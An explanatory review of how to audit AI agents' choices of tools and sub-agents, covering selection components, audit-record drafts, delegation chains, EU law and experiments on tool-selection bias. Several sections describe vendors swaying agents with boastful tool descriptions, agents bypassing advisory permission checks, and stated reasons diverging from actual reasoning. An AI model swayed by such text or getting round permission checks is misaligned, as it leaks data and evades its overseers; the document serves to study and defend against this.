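The frequency term reflects how often the tool came next in earlier sequences. The context term measures how closely the tool's description matches what the agent has just written about its next step. Jia and Li set α to 0.5 in their main tests. The software makes the call itself if the best score exceeds 0.1 and it can fill in the tool's arguments from earlier results. Otherwise the model chooses as usual.

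With a standard agent loop on ScienceWorld, this cut the average number of model calls per task from 23.3 to 17.8. The agent's progress rate, the share of a task's sub-goals it reached, fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.708.

AutoTool could log a score for every candidate each time it makes a choice. But Jia and Li let it make at most 30 per cent of an agent's calls and never two in a row, so the model still makes the rest, as opaquely as before. The frequency term in the score also comes largely from the model's own earlier choices, with adjustments when a predicted call succeeds or fails. If the office agent had used `email_send` for months because the tool's description contains the word "Recommended", the tool would score well on frequency, and the log would show that the agent used it often but not why it started.

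The system in *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) can choose agents by their past results instead. It answers multiple-choice questions with a pool of agents and keeps running averages of each agent's accuracy, latency and cost, weighted toward recent results. An accuracy figure is a better reason to pick a sub-agent than a description that begins "Expert agent". But the system needs the right answers to update the averages. These come with benchmarks but are usually missing in office work, so Zhou and Chan note that live use would require a substitute signal. For `finance_writer`, that might be the number of corrections staff make to each draft.

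### Several proposals and a selector

Scoring works when software can list the options in advance. Many agents act by writing terminal commands, which nobody can list in full. For such agents, *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples the options from the model itself. At each turn, the agent's model generates four or eight candidate actions independently of one another. A second model, the selector, receives the task, the history and the candidates, but not the reasoning behind them. It returns the number of its pick and a rationale of one or two sentences, and the harness executes only the chosen action.

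Using a separate component to rank the options creates a record of real alternatives at every turn. Each alternative is a complete action that the agent's model generated and the harness could have run, whereas a list written afterwards may include options that don't meet these conditions.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the method on 89 terminal tasks, with four attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed, averaged over two selector models.

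| Model that proposes actions | One action per turn | Selection from 4 | Selection from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The gains range from 3.4 to 7.7 percentage points, and agents finished in 40 to 50 per cent fewer turns, but the models generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. Both selectors were stronger models than those proposing the actions, and Bhandari and colleagues didn't try a weaker selector, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the selector's greater ability.

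They also derive a condition for when selection helps. Let g be the average amount by which the best of the candidates beats a single sampled action, and let ε be the average amount by which the selector's pick falls short of that best candidate. The improvement in the agent's expected performance is then

ΔJ = E[g − ε] / (1 − γ)

where E averages over the situations the agent meets, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. Selection helps if the selector's errors cost less than the choice of candidates gains. The log contains the candidates but neither g nor ε, because the harness never runs the rejected actions and nobody learns how they would have turned out.

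In one failed run, such a log lets a reviewer find the turn where the run went wrong and see that better options were available. The task was to merge user data from three sources and report conflicts under the keys `source_a`, `source_b` and `source_c`. Six of the eight candidate scripts used those keys, but the selector picked one that used `a`, `b` and `c`. Its stated reason was that this candidate wrote and ran the script in a single step. The attempt failed because of the keys, although the same agent without a selector had passed all four of its attempts.

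The selector's rationale, though, is again only a model's account of its own choice, and the pattern of its picks is better evidence. Bhandari and colleagues could compare those picks with random ones because the rejected candidates had been recorded. They found that the selector favoured actions that edit files or run tests over those that only read.

The candidates are also limited to what the agent's model produces. Suppose the office agent's model names `email_send` nine times in ten. The chance that all four samples name it is then about 66 per cent, and with eight samples it is about 43 per cent. In those cases the log would hold several near-copies of the same call, with no mention of the company's own mail server.

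### Agents built from explicit goals and plans

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, an older type, programmers define the agent's beliefs, goals and the plans it can choose from as explicit data, and the agent selects a plan by checking which conditions hold. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses those data to answer questions of the form "why did you do X instead of F?"

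In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen using its own staff card or a colleague's, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good coffee from a shop if it pays. These goals, conditions and actions form a tree, with alternatives as branches. If the agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen, a user can ask why it fetched the card. The software then returns six factors: the goal of kitchen coffee, three beliefs (it had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was out) and two preferences (its own card over a colleague's, and the kitchen over the shop).

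If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the software finds the point in the tree where those two actions diverge and drops the factors that don't affect that choice. The two remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred it to a colleague's. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of such contrastive answers stayed roughly the same once the full explanation had more than ten factors.

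These answers come from the same data that selected the action, so they can't misstate how it was selected, as a model's written reason can. But they sometimes explain little. When several options were open, the method reports that the agent valued the chosen one more highly, which it infers from the choice itself. To find out why the agent valued it more, a programmer has to add those values to the tree.

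Winikoff also tested the explanations with people and analysed 104 participants' answers. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median ratings on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When all the participants compared the two kinds directly, they preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

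Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that long explanations may lower confidence, and that a contrastive explanation disappoints when it rules out something the reader never expected, such as the robot flipping the pancake by tossing it. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative themselves.

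The study measured trust and self-rated understanding of systems that behaved well, so we can't tell from it whether a contrastive answer would help the security officer spot a bad choice. The officer at least has an obvious alternative to ask about, `send_email`.

### The email choice as a ranking

Suppose the company moves the choice of email tool into a ranking component. The model still writes the message, but its output now specifies "a way to email this report to the board" instead of a particular tool. The component finds three suitable tools among the 60 in the catalogue. The company has a rule that unpublished figures may go only through its own systems or approved suppliers, and the approved list includes the rented office suite but not the delivery firm. The rule, the weights and all the scores below are invented.

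| Tool | Rule on unpublished figures | Match to the request (weight 0.6) | Past reliability (weight 0.3) | Copy in the archive (weight 0.1) | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | Passes | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | Chosen |
| `mail_send` | Passes | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | Second |
| `email_send` | Fails: supplier not approved | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | None | Removed |

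The officer can now use the table to answer Winikoff's kind of question, such as why the component chose `send_email` instead of `email_send`. It did so because the rule excluded the delivery firm. The total is a weighted sum, so the difference in each term explains why `send_email` ranked above `mail_send`. `mail_send` was 0.03 ahead on its match to the request, `send_email` was 0.10 ahead for the archive copy, and the two were equal on reliability.

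Data location was only background information in the agent's decision record, but here it determined the outcome. Unless the company had approved the firm that runs `finance_writer`, the same rule would exclude it, and the drafting would go to `report_drafter`.

### Where the opacity comes back

Suppose nobody had written the rule. `email_send` enters the ranking with a match score of, say, 0.95, because its description mentions reports. Its total is 0.87, the highest. The record is complete and every sum in it is correct, but the figures still go to the outside firm.

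The match score compares the request with a sentence that the delivery firm wrote about its own product, probably using vectors that a language model computed. The word "Recommended" can raise that score, just as it might have swayed the agent, and the record would show 0.95 without the reason for it. Critics can raise the same objection to each input. If a model proposes the candidates, the record can't show why others were left out. If a model labels the report as containing no unpublished figures, the rule never applies. If a model rates each tool's suitability from 0 to 1, the rating is still the model's own account of its judgement, expressed as a number.

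Chernov recognises one version of this problem, in which someone who can edit the registry could add a capability with a false trust level and the decision layer would rely on it. Chernov proposes restricting who may register capabilities and considering independent checks of their descriptions. These measures help with a company's own tools, but less with a catalogue that outside vendors fill.

Supporters can reply that the opaque parts are now smaller and easier to find. The officer can see that the match score decided the outcome, reduce its weight, and rerun the ranking on last month's requests. This is a good reply for the email tools, where the company can check reliability, archiving and data location, but it is much weaker if nearly all of the total score comes from one model's rating.

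Fixed rules also make an agent somewhat less flexible. Chernov describes a company with two conflicting policies. One keeps personal data in Europe, and the other requires a highly trusted tool for sensitive financial data, but the only such tool runs in the United States. No tool is allowed for a dataset that falls under both policies, and the company finds this out only when a request fails. Zhou and Chan note that hand-written routing rules are easy to interpret but take expert effort and adapt poorly to new kinds of task. A language model can read the description of an unfamiliar tool and use it immediately.

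A company might therefore use rules and rankings for a few consequential choices, such as where confidential files go, and let the model make the rest. Its log should then record which component made each choice, because a score explains only the choices that the scoring software made. The company would also have to identify the consequential choices in advance, and before the leak, it might not have counted sending an email to the board as one.

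## The case for recording actions and permissions, and treating stated reasons as claims

People who design audit systems often want to record facts that somebody other than the agent can confirm: who asked for the work, who authorised it, what the agent called, what came back, and which requests the software refused. This is a more modest goal than recording how the agent chose. If the model also gave a reason, the log can keep it, but only as a claim the model made at a certain time.

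The case for recording actions is clearest in a dispute. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. To get a refund, the user has to know whose agent was at fault. Each company could present its own model's stated reasons, but each benefits if those reasons place the fault elsewhere. A record of the messages between the agents would show where "cheap" was dropped from the request.

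Facts of this kind would also let the security officer act without speculating about what happened inside the model. If the access rules allowed the office agent to send unpublished figures through an outside firm, the rules were at fault, whatever the model's reason for using `email_send`. If the rules forbade it, something bypassed them, and the officer can try to find out how.

### Proposals at the IETF

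Several engineers have proposed formats for these records as individual Internet-Drafts, none of which the IETF has adopted. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind, who works at Ericsson, requested a meeting to form a working group on the subject. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), lists questions that current logs leave open: who initiated an action, under which authority, and how permissions changed during the run. The list doesn't include why an agent picked one tool over another. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's history.

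Kühlewind and Birkholz published the latest version of their own draft on 7 September. It describes an architecture and leaves the field names for later. The user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own parts, so the auditor doesn't depend on a single observer. The draft proposes four types of record, shown here with invented entries for the office agent.

| Record | What it holds | Entry for the office agent |
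|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | The finance director's instruction to prepare the report and email it to the board |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The office agent lets `finance_writer` read the quarterly spreadsheets until 5 p.m. |
| Action | A call, at the point where it took effect | The office agent calls `email_send` on the finance director's behalf |
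| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, its trigger and the person or system responsible | The office agent gains permission to email board members under a standing rule |

Each record includes an identifier for the whole run and another for the event that led to it, so an auditor can start at the email and follow the links back to the instruction.

The design assumes that the auditor doesn't trust the agent. Each tool or service records the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports sending. A separate auditing service signs the records, because an agent's log of its own behaviour isn't enough to convince a third party. The design can also use attestation, which provides evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time, and a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry so that nobody can later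 deny the entry existed.

If the delivery firm kept such records, the officer could compare its entry for the email with the office agent's. But the firm might refuse to record anything, and Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture doesn't solve this problem or that of collusion among all the parties. They also exclude alignment, meaning whether the model behind the agent pursues the goals that people intended.

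The model's reasons are a small part of this design. An interaction record may include the model's reasoning text, if exposed, alongside the prompts and approvals. The May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, used the example of an assistant whose restaurant booking has an unexpected result, and said that ordinary logs give little insight into how the assistant decided. The September version drops this example and adds the flight, which suits the design better because the proposed records can show which agent changed a request but not why an assistant preferred one restaurant to another.

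### Storing the content or only its fingerprint

An architecture also needs a format for its entries. Two earlier drafts, both now expired, take opposite approaches to sensitive content.

In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) stores hashes in the log instead of the content itself. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash. The entry for `email_send` would hold the tool's name and a hash of its parameters. An officer who had kept a copy of those parameters could confirm that they were the ones the agent used, but without a copy the hash would be of little use.

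Hashes also link the entries together, since each record contains the hash of the previous one:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(record(N − 1))

The software puts each record into a fixed text form, then hashes it with SHA-256, a standard hash function. If someone edits record 12, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in record 13. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash for each session in a separate system. The chain can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when it was written.

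In Sharif's format, a "decision" record requires the agent to give the kind of decision, such as approving or routing something. The agent may add a confidence figure, a hash of its reasoning, and `alternatives_considered`, which is only a count. In Sharif's example, a payment agent approves a transfer of £500 with a confidence of 0.97 and two alternatives considered, which the log doesn't name. The session's first record lists the agent's three enabled tools, for transfers, sanctions checks and balance queries. The alternatives could have been the other two tools, but they could equally have been rejecting the payment and referring it to a person.

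When a person overrides the agent, the log can use an optional field to store the action that the agent would otherwise have taken, together with the person's reason. If the officer had stopped the email in time, `email_send` would appear there. `send_email` would not, because the model passed it over and the field covers only options that people reject. For a delegation, Sharif requires the receiving agent's identifier, its trust level (how thoroughly the software verified its identity) and a hash of the task. The record has no field for why the agent picked that delegate.

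*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a format that includes the content itself, with entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A digital signature can cover the whole record. The reasoning entry holds plain text or, if the provider withholds that, an encrypted version. Kühlewind and Birkholz name this format as the main candidate for their interaction records.

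With it, the officer could read whatever the provider released of the reasoning that preceded the `email_send` call. But Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible chain of thought might diverge from the reasoning that produced its actions. The signature can show that nobody has altered the text since the recorder signed it, but not that the stated reason is true. None of the entry types has a defined field for rejected options, but the format permits extra fields, so a harness could attach the 12 tool definitions.

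### Refusals, and which event came first

Most audit logs record actions, so a refused request may leave no record. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) proposes recording the permission decision instead, because a decision exists whether or not an action follows. Whenever an agent asks to do something, the component that checks permissions signs a record of its answer. B requires this component to keep refusals and protect them as carefully as approvals, arguing that refusals are the records people most often need and systems least often keep.

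Recording refused calls could change the officer's view of the leak. Suppose the office agent first tried `send_email`, but the permission check blocked the call because the attachment exceeded a size limit, and the agent then used `email_send`. A log of only successful calls would suggest that the agent had ignored the company's own mail server. A log that included the refusal would show that the agent had tried the internal server first, and that the size limit had contributed to the report being sent outside the company.

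However, if the agent could get around the check, a refusal doesn't show that the action didn't happen. If the check was only advisory, the agent may have gone ahead anyway. B therefore requires each record to state whether the component that made the decision also enforces it.

B's other main point is that two matching records don't show which event came first. Suppose the company's log records permission for the email, the delivery firm's log records its delivery, and both contain the same hash of the attachment. The match is evidence that both records concern the same file, but an employee might have approved the email an hour after it went out. B calls agreement between records "correspondence" and an established order "precedence", and requires a label on any record that can establish only correspondence.

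If neither firm trusts the other's clock, their own timestamps can't establish whether the permission came before the email. B suggests having the permission component generate an unpredictable code that the delivery firm needs to send the email. Because the code didn't exist before the decision, a delivery that used it must have come later. The code must be single-use, or one permission could cover any number of emails. It also needs a time limit, or an agent could use an old permission months later. Alternatively, independent services could timestamp both events, but this works only if the delivery firm takes part when it sends the email.

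In B's draft, a "decision" is a permission. The record shows whether the agent could use `email_send`, but not why it asked to. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), another Internet-Draft, uses the word the same way for receipts that record the tool and the result of a policy check. A related draft, *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), cites a list of minimum audit fields that includes the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the authorisation decision.

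The permission check applies only to what the agent asks for. In the original example, the office agent never asked to use `send_email` or `mail_send`, so even a perfect permission log would not include either tool.

### Following authority along a chain of agents

Permissions are harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing access-control software considers only one agent in a chain, typically the latest caller. If `finance_writer` asks for the company's spreadsheets, the software may check that agent's access without checking whether the office agent had the right to pass that access on.

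Tallam would check the whole chain. Each agent can pass on some of its authority but never more than it has, so the authority of the last agent is whatever all the steps have in common:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here Cᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at step i, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. Suppose the finance director can read all the accounts, send email and approve payments. The director lets the office agent read the accounts and send email, and the office agent lets `finance_writer` read the quarterly spreadsheets until 5 p.m. Until then, `finance_writer` can read only those spreadsheets. If it claimed permission to approve payments, the check would reject the claim, because the office agent never had that permission.

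Tallam also wants permissions to depend on what happened earlier in the run. An agent that has read confidential material might lose the right to send anything outside the company, including emails the rules would normally permit. Such a rule could have stopped the office agent at `email_send` without anyone needing to know its reasons. In Tallam's tests of a core implementation, authority narrowed correctly in every trial, but Tallam leaves a full benchmark test with live agents for later work.

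Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending the record of the chain along with the work when it crosses company boundaries. Suppose `finance_writer` hires a third firm's agent to draw charts. The credentials or headers sent with the request could list the finance director, the office agent and `finance_writer`, in that order. The chart agent could add itself but couldn't remove or reorder the earlier names. An auditing service at either firm should be able to interpret the hand-over without access to the other firm's internal systems.

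The chart firm could also learn from the same chain who else took part and roughly how large the job was. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the chain at its boundary with an opaque identifier. This protects the company's information, but an auditor at the chart firm might then need the company's help to identify the earlier parties.

A delegation chain would still improve on the officer's trace, where `finance_writer` was a single line. If every firm kept its records, the officer could learn that the spreadsheets had reached a third firm, on whose authority, and for how long. The chain shows that the office agent was allowed to use `finance_writer`, but `report_drafter` might have been eligible for the same permissions. The chain would look the same whether the model had compared the two sub-agents carefully or had just favoured the one with "Expert agent" in its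 description.

### Checking a reason against something the agent doesn't control

Auditors can still make some use of the model's reasons. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes that every agent in a chain log a structured rationale, including its justification for selecting a tool or sub-agent but not necessarily its raw chain of thought. Solozobov notes that a model can cite constraints that had no effect on its output, and therefore wants deterministic checks to support the rationale before anyone treats it as evidence. Ordinary software runs these checks and gives the same answer for the same input, such as whether a call satisfied an access rule.

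Solozobov's proposal comes from comparing how well different kinds of system can document their decisions. Evidence is "fillable" if the system routinely produces it, and "partially fillable" if someone must add logging or other tools. It is "unfillable" if the system's design makes it impossible to recover, and "opaque" if it exists inside the system but nothing exposes it. The last column below gives the ratings Solozobov expects if agents cooperate with the proposed logging.

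| Evidence about a decision | Rule-based software | AI agents now | AI agents with the proposed logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Fillable | Partially fillable | Partially fillable, but stronger |
| Logic | Fillable | Opaque | Opaque |
| Boundary, such as a threshold | Fillable | Unfillable | Unfillable |
| Indicators of quality | Fillable | Opaque | Partially fillable |
| Overrides and escalations | Fillable | Unfillable | Partially fillable |
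| Time and order | Partially fillable | Partially fillable | Partially fillable, but stronger |

Five of the six properties are rated fillable for rule-based software, three for systems that combine rules with machine learning, and one for older machine-learning models with human oversight. None are rated fillable for AI agents, even with the proposed logging.

These ratings are one independent researcher's judgements and have not been tested empirically. They apply to systems in which an orchestrator delegates to sub-agents that may delegate further, and Solozobov says simpler agents may have fewer of the problems. The rating for logic also seems debatable. Solozobov calls the logic of older machine-learning models fillable because developers can save the weights and reproduce the output from the same input. A company that runs an open-weight language model can also save its weights, and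 can often reproduce a choice by fixing the random draws. Reproducing an output doesn't explain it in words for either kind of model.

The advice about anchoring is more defensible. If the office agent wrote that `send_email` was unavailable, the harness's tool list would prove it wrong. If it wrote that `email_send` supports attachments, the tool description would confirm this, but the other two email tools support attachments too. If it wrote "recommended for reports", that would match the description whether or not it affected the choice. The independent loggers in the Agent Execution Record have the same limitation.

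Even this limited checking depends on access, as Solozobov points out. The office agent's owner could check the agent's reasons for choosing `finance_writer` against the sub-agent's description and contract, but could not do the same for `finance_writer`'s reasons for choosing its own tools.

### What EU law requires

The EU rules most relevant here do not expressly require a company to record the tools or sub-agents that its agent passed over. The closest requirements are the EU AI Act's logging duties, which apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that emails a quarterly report to a board would normally fall outside the list.

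Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer, which must also monitor the system in use.

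Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. According to Birkholz and colleagues, these logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits candidates that the system ranked lower. For other high-risk systems, a refused tool call could well count as an event relevant to risk, for instance if an agent keeps requesting data it isn't allowed to see. It would be harder to argue that a tool the model never called counts as an event.

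These duties don't apply yet. Sharif gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, which was correct in March, but an amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law. Sharif also attributes the six-month rule to Article 12, but it is in Article 19.

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer relied on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article is in a separate chapter from the logging duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so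 it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

The officer couldn't use Article 86 to find out why the agent chose `email_send`, since the choice wasn't a decision about a person. Suppose instead that a recruitment agent picks one of two scoring services, and the employer turns down an applicant because of the score. The applicant could ask what part the AI system played, but it isn't clear whether the choice of scoring service would count as a main element of the decision. The applicant would have a stronger argument that it does if the other service would have given a passing score, though the employer might need to run that service to find out.

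The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result, and that a complex mathematical formula alone wouldn't be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

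The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for agents that make such decisions. A plausible reason written by a model wouldn't meet it if something else had produced the result. The court also suggested that a company could explain a decision by showing how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company could do this by rerunning the credit check with, for example, a higher income, even if it had never logged the options its agent passed over.

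## The case for inferring the criteria from repeated choices

An experimenter can test what affects an agent's choice of tool by giving the model the same requests many times, changing one feature of the options and holding everything else fixed. Rerunning a credit check with a higher income tests the effect of income in the same way. If the model picks a tool far more often when its description contains the word "Recommended", then the word affects the choice. Supporters of this approach argue that anyone who wants to know an agent's criteria should measure them this way. The method doesn't rely on the agent's own account, and it works even when the model runs on another company's machines, because the experimenter only has to send inputs and count the tool calls that come back.

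### Changing one field at a time

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this kind. The study began with the metadata of 367,174 tools from public MCP registries and found that tools with the same job often differ mainly in their parameters. After deduplication, 169 records named `send_email` had 78 different sets of parameters. For example, one tool might call the recipient `to` and another `recipient_id`.

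Li and colleagues then built tools for five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, reporting a software issue, placing an order and proposing a code change. In each trial, a model received a request and two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in only one field (the server name, tool name, description or parameter schema). The researchers rotated the order so that each tool appeared equally often in each position. They recorded which tool the model called but did not run it. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus.

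To separate the effect of a field from the effect of position, they used a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices among alternatives:

P(i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)

P(i) is the probability that the model picks the tool in position i. xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common form of the name or schema under test, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. β measures how strongly the model prefers the form coded 1, and γᵢ measures how much position i helps a tool compared with the last position. The sum in the denominator covers all the tools on offer. The other three fields are the same for every tool, so their effects cancel.

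In the email task with three tools, β for the parameter schema was 4.13 for GPT-5.4 mini. If one tool has the common parameter names, the other two don't, and position is ignored, the favoured tool has a weight of exp(4.13), or about 62, and the others have 1 each. The model should therefore pick the favoured tool with a probability of 62/64, or about 97 per cent. If parameter names made no difference, that probability would be 33 per cent.

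| Field | The two forms in the email task | β for GPT-5.4 mini, email task | Clear effects across all tasks and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | `email-server` or `message-server` | 2.39 | 19 of 29 estimates |
| Tool name | `send_email` or `send_gmail` | 1.98 | 6 of 29 |
| Description | With or without an explanation of parameters and results | 1.37 | 21 of 30 |
| Parameter schema | `to`, `subject`, `body` or `recipient_id`, `subject`, `message` | 4.13 | 23 of 28 |

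An effect counts as clear here if its 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero. Parameter schemas had the largest and most consistent effects. In two further comparisons the model picked a tool with the favoured schema every time, so the formula gave no finite estimate. A log that recorded the names of the alternatives but not their parameter schemas would therefore omit the field that most affected the model's choices in these tests.

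A parameter's name can strongly affect which tool a model picks, even when nothing else differs. When Li and colleagues renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in one of two identical email tools, the five models picked the renamed tool in only 1 to 10 per cent of trials. Renaming `to` as `receiver` had much less effect, and models still picked that tool in 35 to 51 per cent of trials. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account number, while the request supplies an email address. A further test supports this explanation, because the bias against the renamed tool largely disappeared when they gave the recipient field the same description in both tools.

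Despite these preferences, the models still respond to what a tool can do. In another test, only one of two email tools had a field for copying people in. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models mostly took whichever tool came first. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose the tool that could send one, even if it came second, in every valid trial. But when that tool also used `recipient_id`, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek picked it in only 53 to 67 per cent of trials, and otherwise chose the tool that couldn't do what the user had asked.

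These figures may not apply to a working agent, mainly because Li and colleagues turned the models' thinking off, or set it to minimal for Gemini. The office agent generated 180 tokens of reasoning before it called `email_send`, and that reasoning might have corrected a preference for the first tool or for a familiar parameter name. Each trial was also a single request, whereas an agent often chooses a tool after reading several earlier results.

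### Preferences among tools that do the same job

Earlier work had concentrated on tool descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (May 2025), Faghih, Wang and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and edited one copy's description. One edit added that the function was "the most effective and widely recommended" for its purpose, which is close to what the delivery firm wrote about `email_send`. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 79.5 per cent of cases and the original in 17.6 per cent. Sellers and attackers can exploit such preferences by changing the text the model sees.

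When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of a tool with the same description, it correctly used the copy listed first in 80.2 per cent of cases and the second in 13.6 per cent. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders, because otherwise a preference for the tool listed first could have looked like a preference for its wording.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured how unevenly models use real services that do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five services, such as weather forecasts or language identification, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of its services could answer. Their measure of bias is

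δ = ½ · Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of services and Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to service i. It is 0 if a model uses all five equally and 0.8 if it always uses the same one. In general, δ is the share of requests that would have to move to make the split even. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated it once for the services and once for their positions in the list.

All seven models tested were biased, but in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the lowest service bias, at 0.25, and the highest position bias, at 0.50. Qwen3 235B scored 0.33 for services and 0.17 for positions. An auditor who looked only at market shares would have rated DeepSeek the fairest of the seven, although its choices depended heavily on the order of the list. The models also wrote a short chain of thought before each call, so this kind of bias can persist despite some reasoning.

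When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parts of the metadata, changes to the descriptions shifted the choices most reliably and changes to the parameters had the least effect. This result and the seemingly contradictory one from Li and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups changed different things. Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that explains each parameter and left the parameter names alone, whereas Li and colleagues changed the names and the structure. The answer therefore depends heavily on exactly what the experimenter changes.

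Some criteria aren't in the model's input. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text dominated by one language-identification service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6 per cent to 12.8 per cent, although its entry in the tool list hadn't changed. If the training data for the office agent's model had included a lot of text about one delivery firm, even a complete log of the model's input wouldn't show that. More generally, a linear regression on seven features of the services, such as how closely a description matched the request, explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in how often models picked them.

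Blankenstein and colleagues propose a simple remedy in which a small model lists every tool that can do the job and ordinary software picks one at random. In their tests, 99.6 per cent of the tools on these lists were suitable, and the lists included 89 per cent of the suitable tools available. The method spread GPT-4.1 mini's choices much more evenly across the tools. The log would also be easy to read, because it would contain only the list of eligible tools and the random draw. But the method addresses fairness between suppliers, which is not the security officer's problem. All three email tools can send the report, so a fair draw would send a third of the reports through the outside delivery firm.

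### Planting a flawed tool

An experimenter can also test whether a model notices a particular flaw in a tool. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) does this by adding faulty variants of real tools, called canaries, to an agent's catalogue. Each canary has one kind of flaw, so a call to it suggests which property the agent ignored. The study ran eight models on 120 tasks. For each type of canary, the table gives the share of tasks with that type present in which the agent called it at least once.

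| Canary | What is wrong with it | Average of six larger models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Description exaggerates its powers | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Granularity trap | Handles only one special case, such as one city's weather | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Semantic decoy | Description reveals that it returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
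| Temporal decoy | Has an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Parameter trap | Requires an argument that the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

The larger models usually avoided tools with a visible fault but were more likely to choose tools with boastful descriptions. Asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 used `advanced_convert_units`, whose description promised "research-grade" accuracy, when the ordinary converter would have done. The share of tool calls that went to canaries also varied widely between models of similar standing, averaging 1 per cent per task for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18 per cent for GPT-5.2.

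Two of the canary types are harder to interpret than Anand and Chattaraj suggest. The prerequisite canary's description mentions private resources but not the need for a login, so a model that calls it has at most missed a hint. Choosing a converter described as more accurate isn't clearly a mistake if the input doesn't show that it costs more or works less well. The other four types make a better test because their flaws are visible in the input.

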